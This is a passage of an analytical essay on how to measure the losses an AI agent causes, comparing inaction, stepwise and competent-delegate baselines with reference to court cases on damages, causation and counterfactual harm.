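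The human driver in Waymo's model slowed only from 17 to 14 mph before impact, which takes the same braking distance as stopping from about 10 mph. To stop in time, that driver would have needed to be going roughly 10 mph, or somewhat faster, since a slower car also travels less far before braking begins. A careful person driving at 15 mph could therefore still have hit the girl, perhaps harder than the Waymo vehicle did. Koopman's objection succeeds only if a careful driver would have been going much slower than that or been on another street. That seems plausible outside a school at 8:30 in the morning, but the model can't show whether it is true because it starts when the girl appears.

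The same choice arises with office work. Suppose an agent starts moving a live database without backing it up, the copying fails halfway, and the agent rescues 90% of the tables. The agent looks excellent compared with a person who took over at the moment of failure, who might have rescued only 60%. But a competent person who had handled the whole job would have made a backup and lost nothing.

To find the total loss, the delegate should take over when the firm hands over the task. Later takeovers can help locate the mistake. In the storage example, a competent person who took over on Wednesday would have cancelled the retention rule in time. Leaving the retention rule in place was therefore the decisive mistake, as it would be under Chen and colleagues' rule.

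### When competent people would have done different things

Five good administrators might cut a storage bill in five different ways. Trust law has long dealt with the same problem, since trustees can invest sensibly in many ways. In *Donovan v. Bierwirth* (1985), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, had to decide whether a pension plan had lost money on shares it had sold at a profit.

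In September 1981, LTV offered $45 a share for control of Grumman, an aircraft maker. The trustees of Grumman's pension plan, who were also senior officials of the company, used the plan's money to buy 1,158,000 shares at an average of $38.34 to help defeat the offer. The offer failed and the price dropped to about $23. About 17 months after the purchase, the trustees sold the shares at $47.55. Including dividends, the plan gained $13.2 million.

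The trustees argued that the plan had lost nothing because it got back more than it had paid, which is a starting-state comparison. The Secretary of Labor argued that the plan had lost $15.34 on every share at the moment of purchase, because the shares would have been worth only $23 without the offer. The court rejected both arguments. It compared what the plan had earned with what it would have earned if the money had been available for its other purposes. The evidence from the trial gave three different answers:

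| Where the money would otherwise have gone | Compared with the gain on Grumman shares |
|---|---|
| Short-term holdings similar to cash, as the trustees claimed | About $6.1 million less, so no loss |
| The plan's portfolio of stocks and cash | $1.8 million more |
| The plan's portfolio of stocks | $4.7 million more |

The court held that judges should presume the money would have gone wherever the plan was properly investing at the time. If several strategies were equally plausible, they should presume the most profitable one. Trustees who had breached their duty could rebut this presumption only by proving that the plan would have earned less, and any doubt counted against them. The court sent the case back to the lower court to calculate the loss.

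It also refused to let trustees delay the assessment of a loss by holding on to a bad investment in the hope that it would recover. If the trustees had not sold the investment, the trial court could choose the assessment date itself. Anyone judging AI agents needs a similar rule, because a supplier that could choose the review date would pick one that suited it.

#### Applying the rule to options

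Suppose three equally likely competent delegates would have left an option's reachability at 1, 0.8 and 0.5, respectively. The table compares four ways of penalizing an agent that left it at 0.6 and one that left it at 0.4.

| Rule | Agent left 0.6 | Agent left 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No charge if any competent delegate would have done as badly; otherwise compare with the best | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average the delegates, then compare | 0.17 | 0.37 |
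| Compare with each delegate, then average the shortfalls | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| Compare with the worst competent delegate | 0 | 0.1 |

The first row adapts the court's rule to options. The charge is 0 for an agent that did no worse than some competent people would have done, but it jumps to 0.6 for an agent just below that range. Such a jump makes sense for trustees who have misused other people's money, because the court wanted to deter abuse. The rule is also about who should bear the uncertainty, and it doesn't establish which investment the trustees would have made.

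The third row follows the definition of Richens and colleagues, which takes the maximum for each delegate before averaging, so a delegate who would have done worse than the agent can't cancel out one who would have done better. This seems the best of the four for a judge who only wants to know what the agent caused. It needs a probability for each delegate, which a firm can estimate by giving Monday's task on paper to several administrators who don't know how the week ended. If four out of five would have kept the snapshot, its baseline reachability is about 0.8.

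Whichever rule a judge uses, each imagined delegate has to be one person who does the whole job. Suppose one administrator would have met the savings target by deleting old videos and keeping the test data, and another by deleting the test data and keeping the videos. If the judge picks the best result for each option separately, the imagined delegate keeps both and so saves nothing. The appeals court avoided this mistake by comparing complete strategies.

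### Work that no human could do as fast

An agent might sort 50,000 files in ten minutes, a job that would take a person weeks. If the imagined delegate gets only ten minutes, she will open just a handful of files, and the baseline will be almost the same as inaction. If she gets as long as she needs, offers and deadlines will lapse while she works, and the baseline will include losses that the agent's speed avoided.

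The firm's deadline is a better guide than either. In the storage example the work was due on Friday, so the delegate has until Friday. For a job too big for one person, the judge can imagine a team, or take a sample of the agent's decisions and ask what a competent person would have decided in each case.

Speed can cause a loss. Suppose a person and an agent both misunderstand an instruction and start deleting the wrong folders. The person deletes 40 in an hour before a colleague notices and stops her. In the same hour, the agent deletes all 5,000. If the firm had given the job to the person, it would still have 4,960 of those folders. A judge who considers only whether a competent person might have made the same mistake would miss this difference. The judge also has to consider what would have happened after the mistake, including the chances that the person's slower pace would have given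 others to step in.

An agent's speed also gives it opportunities that a human delegate would never have had. If a supplier offers a discount at three in the morning that expires after 90 seconds, no administrator would have accepted it, so by this baseline an agent that ignores it causes no loss. That seems wrong if the firm bought the agent to catch such offers. Some people who responded to the British government similarly complained that a human standard is too low for vehicles with better abilities than ours. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. A firm can define one for a single job by stating in the task what it expects the agent to do that a person couldn't. The judge can then give the imagined delegate the same ability.

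### Mistakes that competent people also make

Competent people sometimes delete the wrong thing. If the baseline includes all their lapses, an agent can escape part of the blame by making a common mistake. Suppose one in five administrators would have carelessly deleted the snapshot. The snapshot's reachability in the baseline is then 0.8, and the agent's blame for losing it falls by 20%.

The work on driving suggests how to avoid this. The driver in Waymo's model has human reaction limits but is never drunk or distracted. The British draft likewise says that comparisons with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, attentive and obeying the rules. An imagined administrator can similarly have a human reading speed and know only what the files show, but never skip a check she knows she should make. Like Waymo's driver, she is hypothetical, and she is harder to study than real administrators,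 whose habits leave records.

Suppose a colleague had labelled the snapshot "obsolete, safe to delete", and nothing in the firm's systems suggested otherwise. Every competent delegate would have deleted it, so this baseline shows no loss, even though the agent's command destroyed the snapshot and the firm would still have it if the agent had done nothing. That result is useful to a firm deciding whether to replace the agent with a person, but it would mislead a firm that wanted to know how the snapshot disappeared.

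A bad habit shared by a whole trade is more troubling. If hardly any administrators test whether their backups work, a delegate modelled on what they do won't test them, and an agent that relies on a broken backup counts as causing no loss. A delegate modelled on what administrators know they ought to do would have tested the backup, so the agent would be responsible for the loss.

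## Whether the baseline should say what would have happened or what should have been done

A baseline that describes how people should work can include a delegate who tests her backups because she knows she ought to, even if hardly anyone in her trade does. The inaction baselines include no such delegate, because they describe only what would have happened, however bad. The difference matters most when an agent could have saved an option and didn't.

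### A bad default

In a comment on Vika's 2020 post, Adam Shimi asked whether a baseline should itself be judged good or bad, since it sometimes describes what should happen and sometimes what shouldn't, as when a car runs over a pedestrian because nobody brakes. He thought an agent should depart from a bad baseline and be penalized only for departing from a good one.

Vika replied that the baseline describes only what happens by default. Specifying what should happen would usually require human judgments about each particular environment, and impact measures are meant to work without them. Turner replied to Shimi, "how do you know what should happen?"

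This fits the purpose of the research, which Krakovna described on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a minimal form of value alignment that relies on rules of thumb such as having a low impact. A baseline full of duties would require much more than such rules.

Shimi accepted that the baseline describes a default, but still felt that killing someone by doing nothing is different from not killing someone by doing nothing. Vika answered that impact measures don't include such judgments. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, she said, the death isn't the agent's responsibility. She suspected that the word "killing" implied responsibility, and asked whether his question would still make sense without it.

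Vika and Shimi seem to have had different cases in mind. Vika's answer is convincing for a death that has nothing to do with the agent, but less so when the agent set the car moving. Even then, the judge doesn't need a baseline of what should have been done, because the judge can already attribute the death to the agent by using inaction from before the drive as the baseline. Shimi's question remains only for losses that an agent did not set in motion but could have prevented.

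Vika's reason for leaving duties out matters less to a judge, who usually has written instructions for the job. But a judge has another reason to keep a neutral baseline, because two parties can then agree on what the agent did even if they disagree about what it should have done.

### The email that nobody sent

The lapsed quote in the storage example is a loss of this kind. The idle version of the inaction baseline and the stepwise baseline both miss it, because the agent did nothing about the quote and does nothing about it in either baseline. The difference is therefore zero, however much the quote was worth and however easy it was to ask for an extension. A longer rollout would not change this.

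The competent-delegate baseline shows a loss only because writing to the supplier is part of the imagined delegate's job. If the firm had told the agent to leave all quotes to the purchasing department, a competent delegate would have left this one alone. The baseline would then show no loss, even if the agent did exactly the same things and the quote lapsed on the same Wednesday.

Without some such duty, far too many people would count as causes. The firm would still have the quote if anyone there who could write to the supplier had asked for an extension, or if the supplier had offered one unprompted. The judge singles out the agent because the firm had given it the supplier mail to handle.

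English negligence law has a similar rule. It distinguishes making matters worse from failing to confer a benefit, and in general nobody is liable for the second (UK Supreme Court summary of *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, 2024). A note on the case from 39 Essex Chambers (2024) lists some exceptions, including having special control over the source of a danger, stopping someone else from stepping in, and assuming responsibility for protecting a person. An agent given a mailbox has at least been assigned a responsibility, and it may also have stopped colleagues from stepping in if they relied on it to check the mail.

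*Tindall* illustrates the difference between making someone worse off and breaching a duty to them. According to Deka Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), police attended an accident on black ice, where a Mr Kendall had been trying to warn other drivers. The claimants argued that he would have continued if the police had not arrived. After the police left, a fatal accident occurred on the same stretch of ice. If the claimants were right about Mr Kendall, the police made the road more dangerous than it would have been had they never come. The court still held that the police owed no duty to the victim of the second accident.

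### Causation and fault as separate questions

A judge can therefore use two baselines, one to find out what the agent caused and another to decide whether it was at fault. Negligence law also separates these questions, though not completely.

In the UK Supreme Court case *Khan v Meadows* (2021), Ms Meadows asked her GP practice whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and Dr Khan negligently led her to believe that she didn't. She later had a son with haemophilia, who also had autism, an unrelated condition. With correct advice, she would have had the foetus tested and ended the pregnancy. The mistake was therefore a factual cause of the costs of both conditions, but the court held Dr Khan liable only for the costs of the haemophilia.

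The lead judgment sets out six questions, including what the doctor's duty covered, whether she breached it, whether the breach was a factual cause of the loss, and whether the loss was closely enough connected with the duty. To check the last, the court used a second counterfactual, asking what Ms Meadows would have lost if the information she received had been true. Her son would still have had autism, so the costs of his autism fell outside the doctor's duty.

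To establish factual causation, the court asked what would have happened if Dr Khan had given correct advice. Neither comparison used inaction, meaning no doctor at all, as the baseline. An inaction baseline might well have shown no loss, because a woman who had never had the test could have remained unaware of the gene and had the same child. In a case like this, breach and causation are separate questions, but the judge needs to know what the duty was before choosing the counterfactual for causation.

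For an agent, the judge can calculate two figures for each option, one for causation and one for fault:

$$C(o)=\max\bigl(0,\;R_{\text{idle}}(o)-R_{\text{actual}}(o)\bigr)$$

$$F(o)=\max\bigl(0,\;R_{\text{delegate}}(o)-R_{\text{actual}}(o)\bigr)$$

*C* is the loss compared with an idle agent, and *F* is the loss compared with a competent delegate. The five items in the storage example fill all four combinations:

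| | A competent delegate would have kept the option | A competent delegate would have lost it too |
|---|---|---|
| **Open on Friday if the agent had been idle** | Snapshot, log archive | Test environment |
| **Closed by Friday anyway** | Quote | Server |

The judge should calculate both figures for every option. Using *C* as a first filter would remove the quote before anyone asked about fault.

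For an omission, the judge asks first whether the agent had a duty to act, and then whether acting would have saved the option. The second question matters because an agent can be at fault without having caused the loss. If the supplier had gone out of business on Tuesday, an agent that ignored the mailbox would still have been careless, but sending an email would not have saved the option.

The test environment is the reverse case, because the agent caused the loss without being at fault. *C* is 1, but *F* is 0 because the task required the cancellation, so any blame belongs to whoever wrote the task. If the judge reports only *F*, the record omits the loss. The firm still needs to know about it, because a developer may want to test something on Friday, or the firm may decide that its instruction cost more than it saved.

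The agent is blameless only for losing the option as worded. Suppose a careful person would have exported the test data before cancelling the environment, but the agent didn't. "Reuse the test data" is then a separate option, for which *C* and *F* both equal 1.

Courts in England may soon have to answer such questions about real agents. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms (Fountain Court, 2026). The official page, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, says the statement covers harms that nobody inflicted deliberately. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement concludes that established principles can generally resolve these cases. Contract will usually come first between the companies in an AI supply chain. Where no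 relevant contract exists, negligence will often apply, which raises questions of duty, breach, causation and foreseeability. A firm that has lost a quote should therefore first check what its contract with the agent's vendor says about supplier mail.

### Three treatments that beat each other in a circle

Separating causation from fault works for a single agent. It is harder to rank several agents, especially if the judge uses each one in turn as the standard for the next. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show what can go wrong, using three invented treatments for latent tuberculosis. They rank the possible outcomes from 1 to 6:

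1. Death within a year
2. Tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics
3. Tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. Latent tuberculosis
5. A cure with side effects
6. A cure without side effects

With no treatment (A), one-sixth of patients die and the rest stay at 4. With strong antibiotics (B), half end up at 2 and half at 5. With weak antibiotics (C), five-sixths end up at 3 and one-sixth at 6.

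One definition of harm that has been criticised says a treatment harms a patient if she would have been better off with the standard one. Nobody can observe the same patient under two treatments, so trials give only a range for the share of patients who gain or lose. Among three treatments, A, B and C, B is better than A for between one-half and two-thirds of patients, and C is better than B for the same range. Yet A is better than C for between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients, although the first two comparisons would lead one to expect C to be better than A.

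An appendix to their paper gives one full set of outcomes that fits these figures. For six patients, it comes to this:

| Number of patients | A: no treatment | B: strong antibiotics | C: weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Four of the six patients are better off under B than under A, four are better off under C than under B, and four are better off under A than under C. The appendix lists a 6 for the third group under C, but the totals add up only if that number is 3.

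The same thing can happen with agents if the six patients stand for six options and the scores for tenths of reachability, so that a 4 means 0.4. Three agents have done the same job, and each has left four of the six options more reachable than one of its rivals did. A firm that replaced its agent whenever a new one did better on most options could go from A to B to C and back to A, judging each change an improvement.

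#### Counting losses and measuring them

The circle depends on counting how many patients are worse off and ignoring by how much. When treatment changes from A to B, four patients gain one point each and the other two lose two points each, so the gains and losses both total 4. The other two steps also balance. If the judge measures the size of each gain and loss, as Richens and colleagues do in their definition of harm and benefit, all three treatments tie. Sawant and Stensrud also point out that the circle cannot arise when there are only two outcomes, such as an option being open or closed.

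The loss formula measures how large each loss is. It avoids the circle as long as the judge compares every agent with the same baseline, because each agent then has a single total and the totals can be ranked. The ranking may still depend on the baseline. If a judge only counts the patients who are worse off than with no treatment, B harms two and C harms four, so B looks better, even though C beats B in a direct comparison. A firm should therefore choose the baseline before it sees the agents' results, and shouldn't use last year's agent as this year's standard for a competent delegate.

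#### What expected utility leaves out

Sawant and Stensrud propose giving each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and comparing the average utility of each treatment. Once the utilities are fixed, the ranking cannot be circular. This method also needs only the results of each treatment by itself, which a trial can provide, not the unobservable facts about how each patient would have done on another treatment.

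But the ranking depends heavily on the utilities. If the ranks themselves serve as utilities, all three treatments average 3.5. The paper tries two other scales that keep the outcomes in the same order:

| Utilities of outcomes 1 to 6 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The second scale puts B first and A last, and the third reverses that order. Anyone judging an AI agent faces the same difficulty when choosing how to weight options.

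Averages also leave out what happened to the individual. On the first scale, B does no harm compared with A, although two of the six patients in the earlier table ended up with drug-resistant instead of latent tuberculosis. A firm can reasonably accept that omission when it chooses its next agent. But an average over many jobs doesn't show whether an agent caused the loss of last Monday's snapshot, so expected utility cannot replace a counterfactual judgment about a single loss.

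### When a court refuses the comparison

English courts sometimes decline to consider what would have happened, even when a party claims to know. The leading recent example is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), which concerns fiduciaries (people who owe a duty of loyalty to a principal, such as trustees and company directors).

*Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule* (Wilde, 2025) describes a case in which the defendants held senior positions with businesses that were recovering assets for a dead billionaire's family. They disparaged the businesses to the family, resigned, and then won the work for themselves, using confidential information from their old jobs. The trial judge ordered them to pay $134 million, which was their net profit minus a 25% allowance for their work and skill.

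On appeal, they argued that they would have made the same profit if they had resigned before doing anything disloyal. They also argued that they should at least keep half, because without the breach the two sides would probably have agreed to share the profits equally. Seven justices unanimously dismissed the appeal. In the leading judgment, Lord Briggs wrote that a former fiduciary cannot keep a profit "by saying that he would have made it anyway". He called such arguments "illegitimate and irrelevant speculation".

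The majority's main reason was deterrence. A fiduciary tempted to be disloyal should know that any profit will go to the principal, whatever the fiduciary argues might have happened otherwise. Wilde describes a further reason from an earlier case, which is that often only the fiduciary knows the facts needed to test such an argument. An AI agent's vendor may be in a similar position if it holds the only complete logs.

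The judgment gives only limited support for ignoring counterfactuals. Lord Leggatt thought that the rule included a "but for" test, which asks whether the profit would have existed without the breach, and that the defendants failed it. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, also says that they would have lost with or without this test, because the trial judge had found that they would not have made the profits if they had not breached their duties.

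Wilde objects that the court blurred the plea that the defendant *could* have made the profit lawfully with the plea that he *would* have. Only the second is a "but for" argument in the ordinary sense, and Wilde thinks the court rejected it without considering it separately. The distinction is also useful for judging agents, because a vendor that shows the firm could have lost its snapshot in some other way has done little to show that it would have.

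*Rukhadze* also concerns gains, not losses such as a lost option. According to the court's summary, equitable compensation, which a fiduciary pays for losses, does use a "but for" test. Suppose an agent's vendor secretly receives £5,000 from a storage company for every client the agent moves there. If the vendor owes a client firm a fiduciary's loyalty, it would probably have to hand over the £5,000 even if the firm would have chosen that company anyway. But to decide whether the firm lost the option of a cheaper contract, a judge would still have to ask what the firm would have done without the agent's advice.

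A firm could deter losses in a similar way by agreeing with the vendor to charge in full for any unauthorised deletion, whatever would have happened otherwise. That might make vendors more careful, but the charge would be a penalty, and the firm shouldn't record it as a finding that the agent caused the loss.

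## Options that would have expired anyway

To work out how much the firm lost through an agent's deletion or refusal, a judge needs to know how long the option would otherwise have lasted. Quotes and licences expire, and old files are deleted under retention rules, so an agent often removes an option that had only days or minutes left.

Suppose a firm can read its old invoices on a former supplier's website. The supplier will switch the site off at 5 pm on Wednesday and won't extend the deadline. During a Monday-to-Friday job, the firm's agent might leave the access alone, cancel it at 5 pm on Monday, or cancel it at 4:59 pm on Wednesday. In all three cases, the firm can't read the invoices there on Friday. The table shows when a judge would find a loss.

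| Baseline | Agent leaves the access alone | Agent cancels it two days early | Agent cancels it one minute early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Loss from 5 pm on Wednesday | Loss from 5 pm on Monday | Loss from 4:59 pm on Wednesday |
| Inaction (idle version) | No loss | Loss until 5 pm on Wednesday, then none | Loss for one minute, then none |
| Stepwise inaction | No loss | Loss right after the cancellation; none if the judge projects to Friday | Loss right after the cancellation; none if the judge projects to Friday |
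| Competent delegate | No loss | Same as inaction | Same as inaction |

The last row assumes that a careful person would have left the access alone. If she would also have downloaded the invoices before the site closed, she would have kept the option "read the old invoices", and its loss counts against the agent in all three cases.

### Counting option-days

Under the inaction baseline, a judge who looks on Tuesday finds that the early cancellation made the firm lose its invoices, but one who looks on Thursday finds that it caused no loss. Each is right about that day. But the agent did the same thing either way, and its responsibility shouldn't disappear because the review started late.

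A judge can avoid this by adding up the loss over time. Call each day on which an option is open in the baseline but closed in fact an *option-day*. The charge for option *o* is then

$$D(o)=\sum_{t} v_o(t)\cdot\max\bigl(0,\;R_{\text{baseline}}(o,t)-R_{\text{actual}}(o,t)\bigr)$$

where *t* runs over the days since the firm handed over the task, *R*(*o*, *t*) is the option's reachability on day *t*, and *v*<sub>o</sub>(*t*) is what it was worth to the firm to have the option open that day. If every day is worth 1, cancelling the access two days early costs 2 option-days, and cancelling it one minute early costs 1/1,440 of an option-day, or about 0.0007. Those figures stay the same however late the review takes place. Krakovna and colleagues' average over later moments works in a similar way, but its result depends on γ.

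Some days of access are usually worth more than others. If the firm needs the invoices for a tax return due on Tuesday night, access might be worth £500 on Tuesday and £20 on Wednesday. Cancelling it on Monday evening then costs the firm £520, while cancelling on Tuesday evening costs £20.

A quote is different because the firm can accept it only once. An extra day of validity is worth something only if the firm might have accepted on that day. Suppose the quote would save the firm £1,000, and the firm had a 10% chance of accepting it on Tuesday and a 60% chance of accepting it on Wednesday, the last day. An agent that turned it down on Monday night would cost the firm £700 on average. Turning it down a minute before the deadline would usually cost nothing, but it would cost the full £1,000 if a manager was about to click "accept".

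Options with no expiry date need a cut-off, or the loss counted against the agent would grow forever. The firm's usual practice often provides one. If the firm keeps snapshots for 90 days and the agent deletes one that is 20 days old, the firm loses 70 option-days.

The total also doesn't show how the losses were spread. Losing one option for 100 days counts the same as losing 100 options for one day, although the second might stop the firm from working at all. The judge can account for this by giving more weight to days when several related options were closed at the same time.

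### An option with a 30% chance of surviving

When the agent acts, often nobody knows whether the option would have lasted. Suppose a supplier has made all its customers an offer worth 100 to the firm. The supplier's board will vote on Wednesday whether to keep the offer open, and as of Monday there is a 30% chance that it will stay open. The agent declines the offer on Monday without asking anyone.

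As far as anyone could have known on Monday, the offer had a 30% chance of surviving the board's vote. It was worth 100 if it survived, so the agent's charge for destroying it is 30. If the charge is instead calculated after the vote, it is 100 if the board voted to keep the offer open and 0 if the board voted to withdraw it.

Judging by foresight and judging by hindsight are equally severe on average. Over 100 such cases, foresight gives 100 charges of 30, and hindsight gives about 30 charges of 100 and none in the rest, so both total about 3,000. But a firm choosing between two agents should use foresight, because a board's vote doesn't make an agent more or less careful. A firm that wants to know what it lost last week should use hindsight, because it lost either 100 or nothing.

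Hindsight works here because the board votes regardless of what the agent does. If the firm had been the only customer, the supplier might have dropped the matter once the agent declined. Nobody would then learn how the vote would have gone, and the best estimate would remain 30. Later evidence can replace the estimate only if it shows what would have happened without the agent's action.

### The *Golden Victory* and the war clause

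English judges disagreed about foresight and hindsight in *Golden Strait Corporation v. Nippon Yusen Kubishika Kaisha* (2007), a case about the oil tanker *Golden Victory* that reached the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court.

In 1998 the owners of a ship chartered it to a Tokyo company for seven years. Either side could cancel if war broke out between certain countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Iraq. In December 2001 the charterers broke the contract by handing the ship back with nearly four years to run. The arbitrator found that a well-informed person would then have considered war with Iraq "merely a possibility". But the war began on 20 March 2003, before he had assessed the damages, and he found that the charterers would have cancelled because of it.

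The owners accepted the end of the charter on 17 December 2001, when its term had 1,450 days left to run. The war began 458 days later. The Lords held, by three votes to two, that the damages stopped when the war began.

Lord Scott, in the majority, reasoned that the owners should receive only the value of what the breach had taken from them. They had lost a charter with a war clause, which the charterers would have used in March 2003. Lord Carswell agreed, quoting a judge from a 1903 case about the value of coal, "Why should he guess when he can calculate?" If the war had not yet begun when the arbitrator assessed the damages, Lord Carswell would have had him reduce them according to the chance of cancellation, but once it had begun, the arbitrator did not need to estimate that chance.

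Lord Brown thought the arbitrator might have put the chance of war at 30% or 40% as of December 2001. If there was a 40% chance that war would start on the day it did, and no chance of it on any other day, the owners' loss was about 1,053 days judged by foresight (458 days plus 60% of the other 992) and 458 days judged by hindsight.

#### The dissent

Lord Bingham, with whom Lord Walker agreed, would have awarded damages for the whole period. He thought the owners had lost a charter with almost four years to run and were entitled to its value on the day they lost it. He read the arbitrator as saying that the prospect of war was too remote to affect that value. He added that if the charterers had paid promptly, the parties would have settled the matter before the war began. He also thought that commercial parties need to know their legal position without waiting to see what happens next.

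The dissenters did accept that the loss is smaller when an option is already certain to expire. Lord Bingham approved of the result in *The Mihalis Angelos*, a 1971 case in which charterers cancelled three days too early. Their ship was still unloading in Hong Kong and could not have reached Haiphong by the deadline, so they were certain to gain the right to cancel once it passed. The owners therefore lost nothing of value. This is close to the case of the agent that cancels access to a website shortly before the site closes for good. The judges in *The Golden Victory* disagreed only about events that were still uncertain at the time of the breach.

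Goldberg (2015), in *After the Golden Victory*, also prefers the date of the breach, but he sees no conflict between that date and full compensation. In his view, a contract is an asset whose value already reflects what might happen to it, including a war, and compensation should replace the value it lost on that date. In the example of the supplier's offer, the charge would be 30 whatever the board decides.

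Goldberg's approach works best when the lost option had a market price, because the firm could have sold it that day and avoided the risk. Even in the tanker case, it was doubtful that such a price existed. The arbitrator thought the owners could have sold the ship with its charter at a price reflecting the full term. But Lord Scott noted that the charter rights could not in practice have been sold for a lump sum, which nobody disputed before the Lords. A firm can hardly ever sell the option to restore a snapshot. That option is worth only what the firm could later have done with it, so a judge has more reason to use what happened later.

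Lord Bingham's point about prompt payment is harder to answer, because a party can gain by delaying when losses are judged with hindsight. Lord Carswell replied that courts and arbitrators can prevent such abuse by making the parties proceed quickly. Firms can protect themselves by agreeing a review date with the vendor before the job begins.

#### A wheat embargo

The UK Supreme Court applied the same rule to a single sale in *Bunge v Nidera* (2015). *Common law compensatory damages -v- contractual default clauses* (2026), a review of the case by the law firm Hill Dickinson, explains that Bunge had agreed to sell Nidera 25,000 tonnes of Russian wheat. Bunge cancelled the sale when Russia announced an export embargo, which was too early because Russia might still have lifted the embargo before the shipment date. Russia didn't lift it, so the contract would have ended anyway. Nidera claimed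 about $3.06 million, the difference between the contract price and the market price, but received only nominal damages.

According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, market price movements after the relevant date don't affect the damages. Other later events count if they would have reduced the contract's value even without the breach. Hill Dickinson report that the principle remains largely unchanged, and that the court confirmed in July 2026 that a contract needs clear words to give compensation where there is no loss. A firm that wants its vendor to pay for every deleted option at its value on the day it was deleted should therefore write that into the contract.

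### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

In all of these cases, a judge could eventually find out what would have happened, but results alone may not show it, no matter how many cases the judge has. Richens and colleagues describe two treatments with the same 80% recovery rate for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover by themselves. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

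| Out of every 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have recovered untreated, and recover | 50 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, but recover | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |
| Would have recovered untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |

If the default is no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody. The second saves more patients who would have died, but out of every 100 people treated, it kills 10 who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues say this is why doctors systematically prefer the first treatment.

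The figure of 10 assumes that the second treatment is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who wouldn't. It would cause no extra deaths if it killed only patients who were going to die anyway, and 20 if it killed only those who would have recovered. The recovery rates are the same in all three cases, 50% without treatment and 80% with it, so finding the number of extra deaths also requires knowing how the treatment works.

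Two agents can leave the same number of options open even if only one of them destroyed options that would have survived. Suppose a firm has 100 supplier contracts coming up for renewal, and half would renew automatically if nobody touched them. One agent asks every supplier to renew early. Sixty agree, and the other 40 contracts are unaffected, so 20 of those renew automatically. Another agent cancels all 100 contracts and manages to negotiate 80 new ones. Both agents leave the firm with 80 contracts, but about 10 of the 20 that the second agent lost would have renewed if left alone. A log of the cancellations is far more informative here than the final count.

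A firm that cares about this can include it in each agent's score. Richens and colleagues multiply expected harm by a number λ and subtract the result from expected utility. The larger λ is, the more utility the user would give up to avoid harm. If each contract is worth the same, the first agent scores 0.8 and the second scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so they tie only when λ = 0.

It can also be uncertain what would have happened in a single case. Suppose an offer had a 30% chance of surviving, a rude email from the agent cut this to 10%, and the supplier then withdrew the offer. In 100 such cases, the supplier would withdraw 90 offers after the email. If the email never helps, 20 of those 90 (22%) would have survived without it. If rudeness occasionally saves an offer that would otherwise have lapsed, up to 30 of the 90 (33%) could have survived without the email. Based on the known probabilities,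 the charge for an offer worth 100 is therefore between 22 and 33.

### The drone and the refugee camp

So far the judge has asked how much better off the firm would have been without the agent. If something else would have closed the option anyway, that comparison can show no loss even though the agent plainly closed it. This is *preemption*, in which one cause produces a result that another would otherwise have produced.

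Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that must decide whether to bomb one of two nearby camps. One camp belongs to refugees and the other to rebels, who are about to attack and kill all the refugees. The drone can't clearly tell which camp is which. It bombs one, acting only on what it expects to be best for the refugees, but the camp turns out to be theirs.

Under the but-for test, the drone's bombing caused the refugees' deaths only if they would have lived without it. The rebels would have killed them anyway, so by this test the bombing did not cause their deaths, although most people would say that it did.

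Beckers and colleagues use a more elaborate test, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of causation. In plain words, an event caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Some other facts about the case can be kept as they really were so that, with those facts fixed, changing the event would have changed the outcome.
3. The event includes nothing unnecessary, so no smaller part of it would meet the second condition.

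If the judge keeps no other facts fixed, the second condition is the but-for test. In the drone case, the fact to keep fixed is that the rebels killed nobody in the camp. They killed nobody because the refugees were already dead.

| | Drone bombs the camp | Rebels kill the refugees | Refugees die |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | Yes |
| But-for test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern-Pearl test | No | No (kept fixed) | No |

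In the last row, removing the bombing saves the refugees, so the bombing caused their deaths. The rebels' plan fails the test because without it the refugees would still have died in the bombing, whatever other facts the judge keeps fixed.

The last row describes a world with no bombing in which the rebels also kill nobody, even though they were about to attack. It isolates the way the refugees actually died by blocking the other way they could have died. It isn't a prediction of what would have happened without the bombing.

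The test's result depends on how the judge describes the events. If the description includes only the bombing and the deaths, there is nothing to keep fixed, and the test gives the same result as the but-for test. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can disagree about how to describe the events, but think they must spell out the causal structure before they can argue about it properly. This is often easy with AI agents, because a log shows whose command closed the option.

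Under the test, the agent caused the firm to lose access to the website even if it acted only a minute early. We hold fixed the fact that the supplier's switch-off did not end the access, since the agent had already ended it. But Beckers and colleagues count a result as harm only if it is also worse than the default. If everyone expected the site to be closed by Friday, closed access is the natural default for that day, so the agent caused the closure without harming the firm.

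### In defence of the simpler comparison

On the counterfactual comparative account, harming someone means leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have been. A defender of this account can accept that the drone killed the refugees but deny that it left them much worse off, since it took away only the time until the rebels arrived, which may have been an hour. On this view, people are right to feel that the drone did something terrible, but that feeling is a judgement about killing, not about the amount of harm. The weakness of this reply is that many people will find it hard to believe that killing a whole camp did very little harm.

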